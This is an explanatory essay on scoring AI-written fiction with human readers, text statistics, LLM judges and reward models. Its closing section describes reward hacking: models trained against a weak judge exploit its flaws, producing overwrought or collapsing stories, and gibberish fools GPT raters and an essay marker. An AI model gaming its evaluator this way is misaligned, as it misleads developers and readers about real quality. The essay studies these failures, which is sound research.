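Suppose ten readers score two of the magazine's earlier submissions out of ten. All ten give *The Clock*, the competent story about two brothers, a 6. Five give the courtroom story, *Questions for the Witness*, a 9 and five give it a 2. *The Clock* has the higher average, 6 to 5.5, although no reader gave the courtroom story a score near 5.5. If each reader had instead picked the story they preferred, the two would have tied with five votes each.

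The magazine then receives a third story, which gets a 2 from everyone who loved the courtroom story and a 9 from everyone who hated it, so it also averages 5.5. If the magazine has room for two stories and chooses by average, it will print *The Clock* and one of the divisive stories, and five readers will find nothing they rate above a 6. If it prints both divisive stories instead, every reader gets a story they rate a 9. The averages can't show this because they don't include which readers liked which story.

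The judges of a prize with one winner have to agree on a story or accept a majority decision. If they disagree because of taste, a forced consensus may favour a story that none of them dislikes. It also hides their disagreement from everyone outside the jury. The jury can at least record each judge's vote before the discussion and publish these votes with the result.

Reporting a separate score for each group of readers shows where the groups disagree but bases each score on fewer readers. If two readers' ratings typically correlate at 0.3, the average of ten readers' ratings has a reliability of 0.81. Splitting the ten into two random groups of five lowers the reliability of each group's average to 0.68. If the groups instead differ in taste, and ratings within each group correlate at 0.5, each average has a reliability of 0.83. In this example, the split improves reliability only if the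 correlation within groups is above about 0.46.

Evaluators should also choose the groups before seeing the scores. With enough ways to divide readers, almost any story will rank first in some group, and a company could advertise the scores from whichever group liked its model best. Groups that matter for a decision, such as a magazine's subscribers and its editors, are safer than groups a program finds afterwards. For a company comparing models, separate scores are usually worth recruiting the extra readers they require, because an average can hide the fact that half its customers dislike a model.

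High agreement isn't always worth pursuing. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) describes it as a usual goal for tasks with a single best answer, but not for subjective tasks, and warns that annotators may all misread the instructions in the same way.

### How disagreement limits an automatic judge

Suppose 70% of readers prefer the first story in every pair, and a test counts an automatic judge as right when it matches one randomly chosen reader. The judge scores highest by always choosing the first story, which makes it right 70% of the time. Two random readers would agree only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). So by predicting the majority, an automatic judge can match readers more often than they match one another, without having better taste than any of them.

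The limit on accuracy rises if the test uses the majority vote of several readers. With the same 70–30 split, the majority of three readers prefers the first story 78% of the time, and the majority of seven does so 87% of the time. Removing pairs that divide readers raises the limit further. An accuracy of 75% would be impossible to sustain on the single-reader test but unimpressive on the seven-reader test.

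The reliability of human scores limits how closely an automatic judge can correlate with them. If the only error in those scores is random, the correlation should not exceed the square root of their reliability. For HANNA's average scores, that limit is about 0.53 for surprise and 0.75 for complexity, so a judge that correlates at 0.50 with the surprise scores is close to the limit.

Researchers often compare an automatic judge with a typical human judge instead. Liu and colleagues' best LLM judge had an average correlation of 0.44 with the median of three annotators' ratings, while each annotator had an average correlation of 0.40 with the median of the other two. They concluded that the LLM was about as good as an average annotator. The test slightly favoured the LLM, because the median of three ratings is usually more stable than the median of two.

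The students who compared 60 pairs of stories agreed on their overall preference only 51.9% of the time. At that level of agreement, a judge that gives everyone the same answer can, on average, predict a new student's choices at most about 60% of the time. A group of LLM judges scored the story by a "reasoning" model higher in 59 of the 60 pairs, although those stories received only 55% of the students' votes.

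A judge can do better if it is told whose choice it is predicting. One student chose the reasoning model's story 80% of the time and another chose it 37% of the time. A judge that always guessed the reasoning model's story for the first student and the other model's story for the second would have been right 80% and 63% of the time, without reading the stories.

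## Scoring stories by machine

A developer who needs scores for thousands of stories can't wait for people to read them all. Automatic scorers come in three main kinds. Text statistics are formulas that count or compare words. LLM judges are general-purpose language models that follow written scoring instructions. Reward models are trained on examples of which text people preferred.

### Text statistics

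Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. The model works through the text and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then:

Perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln pₙ) / n)

Researchers often use perplexity as a stand-in for surprise, though typing errors raise it too. If a model assigns two words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, their perplexity is 10, the same as if each word were one of ten equally likely options. In "The Ladder", the word "on" is easy to predict after "put the kettle". In "Final Notice", few models would assign a high probability to "the Tuesday" in a list of borrowed things.

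Other statistics check whether phrases are new. The Creativity Index looks for a text's n-grams, or runs of n words, in a huge collection of writing, mostly from the web. For each length from 5 to 12 words, it finds the share of the text's words that don't belong to any matching run of at least that length. It then adds up the eight shares, so a text with no matches scores 8. "To put the kettle on" surely appears online, so its five words count as unoriginal at length 5. At length 6 they count as original, unless a longer run that includes them also appears.

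Embedding distance compares meanings instead. A program converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. The score is one minus the average similarity between all pairs of sentences in the story. A story that keeps repeating itself scores near 0, and one whose sentences are unrelated scores near 1.

To find repeated syntactic patterns, a program replaces each word with its part of speech. "The old man climbed the tall ladder" becomes determiner, adjective, noun, verb, determiner, adjective, noun. The program then compresses the sequence as it would a file. Repetitive sequences shrink more, so a high compression ratio means the writer keeps reusing the same sentence structures.

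Alessandro Tutone, Giorgio Franceschelli and Mirco Musolesi tested seven statistics of these kinds in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (August 2026). They took 100 stories from Reddit and had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 20 each. Then 115 readers rated stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related dimensions.

Most correlations between the statistics and the ratings fell between −0.2 and 0.2. The Creativity Index correlated with rated creativity at only 0.07. Contrary to expectation, readers tended to give stories with higher perplexity, meaning less predictable text, slightly lower ratings for effectiveness (−0.23) and elaboration (−0.21). The strongest positive correlation, 0.29, was between repetitive sentence structures and elaboration. Length may explain this, because longer texts tend to compress better and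 have more room for detail.

Noise in the ratings accounts for some of this weakness, as each story had only 2.2 ratings on average. If these readers agreed about as well as HANNA's crowd workers, even a perfect measure would reach correlations of only about 0.5 to 0.7. The stories were also available in both English and Italian, and 91% of the readers were native Italian speakers, so many may have judged a different version from the one the formulas measured. Even allowing for these problems, a correlation of 0.07 is poor.

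Simple counts did much better on the short Persian texts that Modarres and colleagues studied. The number of distinct words, excluding common ones such as "the", correlated at 0.67 with people's ratings of elaboration. For originality, the researchers multiplied perplexity by a text's distance from the average text on the same topic, which gave a correlation of 0.45. On the human-written texts, their formulas matched the best LLM judge for originality and fluency and beat it for elaboration. However, many of these texts were a single sentence, in which using more distinct words is almost the same as giving more detail. In a 500-word story, a writer can use many different words without developing anything.

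### Rare phrases and creative ones

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested n-gram novelty one expression at a time. They hired 26 professional writers to do close reading, which means examining how each small part of a passage works. The main study used 100 passages, half from fiction in *The New Yorker* and half generated by the models OLMo and OLMo-2. The models' training data is public, so the researchers could measure how rare each phrase was in it.

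The writers judged whether each expression made sense on its own, fitted the passage and was novel. An expression counted as creative only if a writer said it met all three criteria. The writers gave 8,618 ratings in total, including those for a smaller set of passages by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1.

Rarer expressions were more often creative, and an increase in rarity of one standard deviation nearly doubled the odds. Yet in 91% of the ratings for the rarest quarter of expressions, raters did not call the expression creative. A high figure was to be expected, since they called an expression novel in only about 7% of all ratings.

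Measuring rarity also misses good phrases made of ordinary words. A quarter of the creative expressions were less rare than average. A writer praised one of them, "Even when you're here, you're not here", for showing the narrator's emotional distance. GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" was very rare but was judged not to fit its passage.

In the OLMo models' writing, but not in human writing, rarer expressions were less likely to fit their context. Someone who uses n-gram novelty to compare human and AI stories may therefore give the AI credit for phrases that make no sense in context.

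The Creativity Index did help predict which of two passages experts would choose when both imitated the same author. Differences in wording probably matter more to experts comparing passages written for the same task than to general readers comparing stories with completely different plots. This may explain why the correlation in Tutone's study was only 0.07.

### LLM judges

Tutone and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B as their LLM judge. They instructed it to assess the text objectively and gave it the definition of one dimension, such as surprise, and a scale from 1 (no evidence of the quality) to 5 (clear, strong evidence). The judge had to return a score, a justification of at most 30 words and a short quotation from the story.

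At first the researchers asked for all 11 scores at once, but the scores were too similar, much like the halo effect in people. They then asked about each dimension in a separate conversation and repeated this three times, which takes 6,600 requests for 200 stories.

| Dimension | People: human stories | People: AI stories | LLM judge: human stories | LLM judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
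| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
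| Flexibility | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 |

People also gave the AI stories slightly higher averages on every dimension except surprise, though most of those differences could easily be due to chance. The judge's gap was far larger than people's on novelty (0.70 points versus 0.15) but nearly the same on creativity (0.10 versus 0.11). The judge's creativity gap was statistically clear only because the judge gave almost every story a 5 for creativity.

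This bunching may be a bigger problem for developers than the bias. The judge gave every AI story full marks on six dimensions, including originality and creativity, so they can't use its scores to tell which of the five models wrote best.

The human stories got more varied marks, so they better test whether the judge ranks stories as people do. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings match and about 0 if they are unrelated. Tau was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise, where the judge's marks had almost no relation to people's. The result for elaboration is respectable, since tau usually comes out lower than an ordinary correlation and the human ratings were noisy.

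The judge's creativity scores also seem to have measured something different from people's. People's creativity ratings correlated most strongly with their ratings for qualities such as novelty, originality and surprise, while the judge's correlated most strongly with elaboration and not at all with surprise. Stories that were less predictable to the judge itself tended to get lower scores for originality.

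Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories into Italian, which may have made them read more like AI prose and narrowed the gap that people saw. The human and AI stories also answered different prompts, so some of the differences may come from the story ideas. The study tested only one judge, a model much older than GPT-5.2.

Repeating a request three times, as this study did, averages out some of a judge's random variation, but it doesn't correct mistakes the judge makes every time or show how much the wording of the question matters. When Modarres and colleagues paraphrased their questions about short texts without changing the criteria, the judge's new scores correlated with its old ones at 0.64 for originality, but only at 0.33 for fluency and 0.36 for elaboration. To check how stable a score is, an evaluator should therefore try several wordings as well as several runs.

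The researchers in that study also tried showing the judge examples that people had already scored, taking a majority vote among three models, and having models discuss their scores. None of these more elaborate procedures consistently improved agreement with people.

### Finding good and bad phrases

A score for a whole story doesn't show what the judge noticed. Saakyan and colleagues therefore had models read the same passages as the writers and list the novel expressions. In a separate task, the models listed expressions that didn't fit the context. They compared the models' lists with the writers' using the F1 score, which is 100 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. If a model and the writers each list ten expressions, an F1 of 40 means four match.

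GPT-5, given some examples, scored about 41 at finding novel expressions but only 13.5 at finding ill-fitting ones. The writers called roughly as many expressions ill-fitting as novel, so rarity can't easily explain the difference. Random guessing would have scored 9.6 and 2.3, so the model did find some faults. But a novelist using it to find ill-fitting expressions would have to check many false alarms and would still miss many that bothered the writers.

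Some of the mismatch arises because no single list can match three writers who disagree. But GPT-5's weakness with faults also appeared when the researchers used its lists to predict preferences. Experts tended to prefer the passage in which GPT-5 had found more novel expressions, but the number of faults it found didn't predict their choices. That number did help predict the choices of the public on LM Arena, who tended to prefer the text with fewer supposed faults. GPT-5 may have marked unusual phrases as mistakes when experts thought they worked.

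### Reward models

To build a reward model, developers usually start with an existing language model and add a final step that outputs a score. They then show it pairs of texts and adjust it to give the preferred text the higher score. Fein and colleagues trained theirs to make this quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

Loss = −ln(1 / (1 + exp(−(w − l))))

Here *w* is the winner's score and *l* is the loser's. The part inside the logarithm is the Bradley-Terry formula for the chance that the winner wins. If the winner scores 2 and the loser 1, the formula gives 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, it gives 27%, and the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the model in small steps to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

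The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so the scores have no fixed meaning, and adding 5 to every story's score would not change the loss. If readers prefer one kind of ending to another 70% of the time, the loss is smallest when the gap is 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% chance that the preferred ending wins. The model can therefore learn how often readers agree, even though each training pair records only one winner.

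Developers can also train a generative reward model, which reads two texts and writes "A" or "B" to pick the better one instead of giving each a score. Some of these models write out their reasoning first. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained their Writing Quality model both to choose the edited version of a paragraph over the draft and to predict the score from 1 to 10 that each version had received.

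### Why accuracy figures disagree

Accuracy is the share of pairs in which a scorer picks the text that the dataset records as better. The table below shows results from three datasets, including only the English results for WritingPreferenceBench.

| Scorer | LitBench | Writing Quality | WritingPreferenceBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompted judge | 73% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 64% (o3) | 69% (Doubao-1.5-Pro) |
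| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 71% | 46% | 49% |
| Best reward model | 78% | 74% | 82% |

The age of the models can't explain these differences, because DeepSeek-R1 did well on LitBench and no better than chance on the other two. The instructions it received differed somewhat between the studies. For LitBench, Fein and colleagues wrote six prompts and chose the most accurate for each family of models. In some of the six, they asked only which story would get more upvotes, not which was better.

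The kind of text in each pair probably matters more. In LitBench, a judge compares two stories written by people. To see whether the results carried over to AI writing, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write stories from 40 of the prompts. Their reward model then picked the best and worst story for each prompt. Crowd workers preferred the model's best pick 57% of the time and its worst pick 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73% on LitBench but did no better than chance on the AI stories.

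The reward model's drop from 78% to 57% is steep, especially for pairs it scored far apart. Some of the drop may come from noise, because each crowd worker's choice is one person's opinion, while upvotes combine many people's. The stories may also have differed less than the model's scores suggested.

The Writing Quality benchmark mixes several kinds of pairs, and its overall figure is the plain average of five very different results.

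| Scorer | Synthetic Mirror | Art or Artifice | LAMP | Style Mimic | LM Arena | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on editors' corrections | 99.8% | 80.6% | 72.6% | 67.3% | 51.0% | 74.3% |
| Pangram, an AI detector | 100% | 72.6% | 56.5% | 47.3% | 48.4% | 65.0% |
| o3 | 67.7% | 85.4% | 41.4% | 67.5% | 59.6% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o with five examples | 39.5% | 68.8% | 40.3% | 67.3% | 55.5% | 54.3% |
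| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 56.2% | 37.8% | 47.7% | 55.4% | 40.9% |

Each Synthetic Mirror pair contains one text by a famous author and one by an AI, and the famous author's text is always the correct choice. GPT-4o scored 7.5% on these pairs, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because it almost always chose the AI text. Without Synthetic Mirror, the trained model's average falls to 68% and o3's barely changes, so the gap between them shrinks from ten points to about four.

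The trained model also had an advantage on LAMP, because it had learned from other paragraphs in the same collection. On the remaining three datasets, o3 averaged 71% and the trained model 66%. o3's lead is uncertain, since two of the three datasets supply only 144 and 300 of the benchmark's 4,729 judgements. But o3 was clearly better at predicting public votes on LM Arena, which has 1,959 pairs and where the trained model was near chance. The trained model has the highest overall average, as Chakrabarty and colleagues report, but most of its advantage comes from human-versus-AI pairs and from the kind of edits it trained on.

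Saakyan and colleagues found that passages with higher scores from a writing quality reward model had more expressions that professional writers considered creative. This is some evidence that such a model does more than detect AI prose. The evidence is limited because human passages also had more creative expressions than AI ones, so a model that only distinguished human from AI prose could produce the same result.

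*Beyond Correctness* reports results for reward models on WritingPreferenceBench, which contains only AI texts. Models that output only a score averaged 52.7% accuracy, while RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a generative model that reasons before judging, reached 81.8% in English. The paper concludes that judging subjective quality may require explicit reasoning.

That conclusion depends heavily on one model. Two other models in the RM-R1 series also reason first, and they scored 57% and 62.5% in English, while RM-Mistral-7B, an ordinary scoring model, scored 62.6%. One of the four ordinary models in the comparison is a reward model for mathematics, so there is little reason to expect it to judge fiction well. The published English scores for that model and a much larger one are identical in seven of eight genres, which suggests a copying error.

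On LitBench, reasoning lowered the score. The generative reward model and the ordinary one both scored 78%, but a generative version that explained its choice first scored 72%. Perhaps RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B learned something useful that has little to do with reasoning. Testing it without the reasoning step would help settle this.

The paper also reports large differences in accuracy between genres. One model, for example, got only 18.2% of Chinese poetry pairs right. But nearly all the Chinese poetry results are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests there were only 11 pairs. Random guessing would get two or fewer of 11 right about 3% of the time, so one result that low among 21 models is not surprising.

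A judge's score also depends on the labels. LM Arena records a single visitor's vote for each pair, which limits how accurate any judge can be. In the Writing Quality study, no prompted model reached 60% accuracy on LM Arena pairs. LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench leave out some of the pairs that divide readers, so judges can score higher on these benchmarks.

### Newer judges and the order of the texts

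*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) tested newer models on 263 pairs of texts from WritingPreferenceBench, in English and Chinese. Each model judged every pair twice, with the texts in opposite orders. A verdict flips if the model picks the text in the same position both times.

| Judge | Correct overall | Verdicts that flipped | Correct when the verdict held |
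|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 64% | 21% | 68% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59% | 18% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 43% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58% | 62% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 56% | 11% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 46% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 79% | 55% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two, because a judge that changes its answer on a pair is right in exactly one of its two attempts. Kimi-K2.6 gave the most consistent verdicts but wasn't especially accurate. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its answer on most pairs, but it was right on about 72% of the 100 pairs where its answer stayed the same. A developer could accept its verdicts on those 100 pairs and send the rest to people.

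The 2026 models, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6, did no better than the older Qwen3-32B. With 263 pairs, differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the results show no sign of a large improvement. Giving the judges a rubric hardly changed their accuracy on creative writing, except for GPT-5.2, whose accuracy rose to 57%. The models that led Arena in November 2026 are newer than any of these and may judge better.

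### Length and familiar style

A judge's preference for longer texts is hard to detect when the better texts in a dataset also tend to be longer. In WritingPreferenceBench's English pairs, the winners are much longer on average, so a judge might score well just by choosing the longer text. Fein and colleagues avoided this problem in LitBench by balancing the lengths. On other data, an evaluator can check accuracy separately for pairs in which the shorter text won, because a judge with a strong bias towards length will do badly on them.

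The evidence often fits a general preference among LLMs for AI prose, though many researchers say that LLMs prefer their own writing. Tutone's judge was a Llama model, and no Llama model had written any of the stories. Models from different companies produce similar prose, so a judge may favour whatever resembles the text it would write itself. Using a judge from another company therefore doesn't reliably remove the bias.

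The preference also varies with the prompt and the model. Giving GPT-4o five examples raised its accuracy on Synthetic Mirror from 7.5% to 39.5%, and o3 reached 67.7% with no examples. None of these judges was given an author's name, so the preference is separate from the bias that author labels cause.

### Reasons that don't match the scores

LLM judges can explain their scores, which seems to make them easier to check. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) tested whether these explanations describe what changes a score. He had DeepSeek R1 rate 30 texts, from the opening of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* to anonymous forum posts, and read the reasoning it produced before each rating. The model often praised precise vocabulary and word choice.

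He then damaged five famous passages in different ways and had the model score each version five times, out of ten. For example, he simplified the vocabulary of the *Beloved* passage by changing "spiteful" to "mean" and "venom" to "anger".

| Change to the passage | Average loss in score |
|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.41 |
| Imagery removed | 0.56 |
| Uniform short sentences | 1.99 |
| Neutral, generic voice | 2.34 |
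| Simpler sentence structure | 2.78 |
| All of these together | 5.64 |

Simplifying the vocabulary lowered scores the least, although the model had often praised vocabulary. In a smaller test with a second model, QwQ, the drop was almost the same, at 0.40 points. The effects of other changes varied greatly between authors. A generic voice lowered Virginia Woolf's score by 5.7 points and George Orwell's by only 0.4.

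The rows can be compared only roughly, because replacing a few words is a smaller change than rebuilding every sentence and should probably lower the score less, even if the judge gives vocabulary a lot of weight. Moëll made the changes himself, and no human readers scored the damaged passages. Readers might also have thought that "mean" did little harm. Still, the results show that an author who asked this judge for advice could spend a long time improving her word choice without raising her score much.

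DeepSeek R1 may also have scored some texts highly because they were famous. It named the author or the work in its reasoning for six of the 30 texts, all literature or celebrated journalism. It may have kept giving a passage from *Beloved* high marks because it still recognised the book after a few words had changed. Recognition can't be the whole explanation, since the scores collapsed when Moëll made all the changes together.

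To test the effect of fame, he wrote new passages in the style of five famous authors, including Morrison. These averaged 7.8, compared with 9.3 for the originals. But the imitations were presumably also worse than the originals, so this test can't separate reputation from quality. Unpublished work by accomplished writers would be a better test.

Repeating the experiment also changed two of its findings. Simpler vocabulary caused no loss in a single run but had a small effect over five. The loss from the combined changes was slightly larger than the sum of the separate losses in the single run, but smaller than that sum over five runs.

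### The case for machine judges

Machine judges are far cheaper than expert readers. Saakyan and colleagues paid writers about $100 to read and mark ten passages, which took two to three hours. At that rate, paying one writer to read the 96 responses in an EQ-Bench test would cost about $960, while the automated test costs about $10. A developer can therefore afford to run the automated test after every change to a model.

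Language models are also very consistent when the question stays the same. In *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (2024), Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel had language models rate HANNA's 1,056 stories. Across three runs of one model, Beluga-13B, reliability on the six criteria ranged from 0.80 to 0.93, compared with 0.28 to 0.56 across three crowd workers.

This comparison favours the machine, because three runs of one model are more like one person rating a story three times than like three people. Consistency is still useful for checking whether this week's model writes differently from last week's, because tiredness and staff changes don't affect the machine's standard.

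Scale may be the strongest argument for scoring stories by machine. Chhun and colleagues collected about 150,000 ratings and explanations from language models. The models' scores for individual stories agreed only weakly to moderately with people's, but their average scores ranked the systems that wrote the stories very much as people did.

Averaging explains how both can be true. Suppose one system's stories are half a point better than another's, and a judge's score for any story varies by about two points for other reasons. A judge that scores one story from each system picks the better system only 57% of the time, but averaging its scores over 96 stories from each raises that to about 96%. HANNA's systems differed widely in quality, which made them easier to rank than two leading models would be today.

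Averaging scores over many stories removes only errors that vary from story to story. If a judge gives every AI story an extra half point, the average will be half a point too high however many stories it scores. Machine judges are therefore safer for comparing two versions of one model than for comparing a model with people, because the bias may raise both versions' scores about equally. Even then, a version can gain points without writing better if its output moves closer to the style the judge scores highest.

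Developers can also use machine scores to decide which stories people should read. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked nine professional writers to rank versions of the same text and compared the rankings with their reward model's scores. When two versions were within half a point of each other, a writer preferred the higher-scoring one 55% of the time. When the gap was more than three points, this rose to 80%. A developer with a limited budget could rely on the model's scores when the gap is wide and pay writers to judge the close pairs.

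## What happens when a model is trained to raise the score

A judge that ranks ordinary stories fairly well may no longer do so once people use its scores to select stories or to train a model to write them. This is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to collapse when governments rely on them to control an economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Reiter (2025), in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, similarly complains that language models can do well on benchmarks in ways that don't predict how useful they will be.

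### Ten drafts or a hundred

Suppose the magazine has a model write several drafts of one story and prints whichever draft its LLM judge scores highest. Each draft has some quality, *q*, and some ornament, *o*, such as striking images and rare words. Both vary from draft to draft along a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and neither predicts the other. The judge can't tell them apart, so it rewards both equally. Readers want quality and dislike prose that is either overloaded or completely bare:

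Score = q + o

True value = q − 0.5o²

An ornament level of 1 lowers a draft's score with readers by half a point, and a level of 3 lowers it by four and a half. The table shows what the magazine gets on average.

| Drafts to choose from | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Cost of ornament | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.93 | +0.16 |
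| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.87 | −0.09 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.91 | −0.62 |

Choosing from ten drafts is better than taking the first one, but choosing from a hundred is worse than choosing from ten, and choosing from a thousand is worse than taking the first. As the number of drafts grows, the winner's underlying quality and its ornament rise equally fast, but the harm from ornament grows with the square of its amount.

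For a draft with score *s*, the average true value is s/2 − s²/8 − 1/4, which is highest when *s* is 2. A magazine that knew this could print the draft with the score closest to 2, even if others scored higher, but in practice nobody knows where the peak is.

Testing the judge on ordinary drafts wouldn't reveal the problem, because only 8% of drafts score above 2, where a higher score starts to mean a worse story. Across all drafts, the judge's scores correlate with true value at 0.58, a stronger correlation than most of the automatic scorers described above achieved with real readers' judgments.

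Reinforcement learning can produce stories more ornate than any of the original drafts, which choosing among those drafts cannot do. Each training step makes high-scoring stories more common, so the next step starts from a more ornate set.

### Training a small model to write stories

Ye and Benton measured this kind of rise and fall with real stories. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, to write 1,000-word stories on topics of one to five words. Another copy acted as a weak judge, and Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model, stood in for a human expert.

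The researchers instructed Claude to require logical coherence, to mark down clichés, explicit philosophical musings and overwrought writing, and to have no preferences about themes. Claude wrote a detailed critique of each story before scoring it out of 100.

At each training step, the model wrote eight stories for each of eight prompts. Training then made stories that scored above their prompt's average more likely and the others less likely. To find out how much the model could improve, Ye and Benton first trained it directly on Claude's scores. After about 100,000 stories, its average score had risen by 39 points. They then reported each cheaper method's result as a share of that gain.

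| Source of the training scores | Share of the possible gain | Approximate points | Expert judgements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude itself | 100% | 39 | About 100,000 |
| Weak judge with Claude's instructions | 8% | 3 | Only enough to decide when to stop |
| Weak judge with updated rubrics | Up to 35% | 14 | About 50 times fewer than Claude itself |
| Weak judge retrained on Claude's critiques, light version | About 80% | 31 | Up to 20 times fewer |
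| Weak judge retrained on Claude's critiques, heavy version | 100% | 39 | 3 times fewer |

Even the 8% figure makes the weak judge look better than it is. Ye and Benton had Claude check the model every 50 to 100 steps, and when Claude's scores for it began to fall, they went back to the version before the drop. A developer without those checks would have seen the weak judge's scores keep rising and continued training.

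For the rubric method, Claude read ten stories along with its own critiques and the weak judge's, then wrote a rubric meant to bring the weak judge's scores closer to its own. It did this 20 times, and the researchers averaged the scores from the three rubrics whose scores best matched Claude's. They repeated the process for four rounds, but nearly all the improvement came in the first. In later rounds the weak judge gave almost every story close to full marks. If all eight stories for a prompt get the same score, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing. The judge in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, which gave every AI story a 5 on several dimensions, would be useless for training for the same reason.

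Showing the weak judge examples of Claude's grading instead of a rubric generally made over-optimisation happen sooner. Examples chosen separately for each prompt recovered about 35% of the gain, but that run collapsed suddenly around step 700, when the stories became extremely long and began switching languages.

Retraining the weak judge worked much better. Ye and Benton trained it to reproduce Claude's critiques and scores, used it for 500 to 800 steps, then collected critiques of the model's latest stories and trained the judge again. The written critiques were essential. A judge trained only on the scores led to over-optimisation within 200 steps in every round, whereas one trained only on the critiques did as well as one trained on both with the same amount of data. A score of 62 on its own could reflect the plot, the prose or the length, and a critique helps narrow down which.

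The best evidence for fresh feedback comes from a follow-up test. The retrained judges from every round agreed with Claude about equally well on stories by the untrained model. Ye and Benton then trained new writers from scratch, each with one of these judges. Only the judges from the second and third rounds produced the full gain; the first-round judge had seen only the untrained model's stories. The later judges had learned what stories look like after a few hundred steps of training, which a test on the untrained model's stories can't measure.

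An important limit of these results is that the expert was itself a model. Ye and Benton measured all the gains, including the full 39 points, by Claude's scores, so if training had exploited a flaw in Claude's scoring, that would have counted as improvement. The experiment shows how to make a weak judge imitate a stronger one cheaply, but it does not show that readers would prefer the resulting stories.

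The researchers also ran each method only once or twice, and over-optimisation began at very different points in different runs. They left out a common safeguard, a penalty for drifting from the original model, so developers who use it might see over-optimisation later. Rubrics may help less when the judge is stronger. In a second experiment, where Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI research, the judge recovered 39% of the gain with the plain instructions and about 35% with rubrics.

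### Nonsense that scores well

The scores from Ye and Benton's weak judge stopped tracking the expert's after hundreds of steps of training. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, looked for prose that a judge would overrate immediately. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP report from March 2026, he began with a plain text about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. He then made versions with more and more bodily references, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and asked GPT models to rate their literary quality out of ten.

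The most extreme versions were close to gibberish. One included the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum" and described photons whispering prayers. Models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 consistently rated such nonsense higher than the plain text, even with reasoning turned on. Adding nonsense to an argument also changed GPT's rating of it, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

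The plain text is three flat sentences about a man in the rain, so a person who had to mark both texts might also prefer the nonsense. Heilig's result would be more damaging if the models had rated the nonsense above a good paragraph by a published author, but the AFP report doesn't mention such a test.

Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge who wasn't involved, told AFP that the effect may not be "so very different for human beings", since nearly all forms of intelligence have blind spots. The experiment by Haverals and Martin offers some support for this. People and models both favoured whichever text had a human author's name on it, though the models' bias was about two and a half times as strong. The consequences also differ, because a model trained on a single judge only has to satisfy that judge, whereas a writer who fools one member of a jury may annoy another.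 Shevlin also warned that processes with little human oversight are "ripe for exploitation".

Les Perelman, a writing researcher at MIT, had used a similar trick on an older kind of automated marker. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes a program that he and three students built in 2014. Given up to three words, it produced a gibberish essay, with sentences such as "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration". He submitted 38 of these essays to a practice site for the Graduate Record Examination, an American test for university applicants, where a program called e-rater marked them from 1 to 6. Sixteen got a 6, and 14 of those were between 950 and 999 words long. Abraham Lincoln's Gettysburg Address, which is under 300 words, got only 2s and 3s from several early essay-marking programs.

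The essays did well because e-rater scored vocabulary by how long and rare the words were, and organisation by the number and length of paragraphs. Each measure was chosen because it matched human marks on real student essays. Perelman compares this to judging how well read people are by the bookshelves in their houses, which usually works but fails when an interior decorator has bought the books by the foot.

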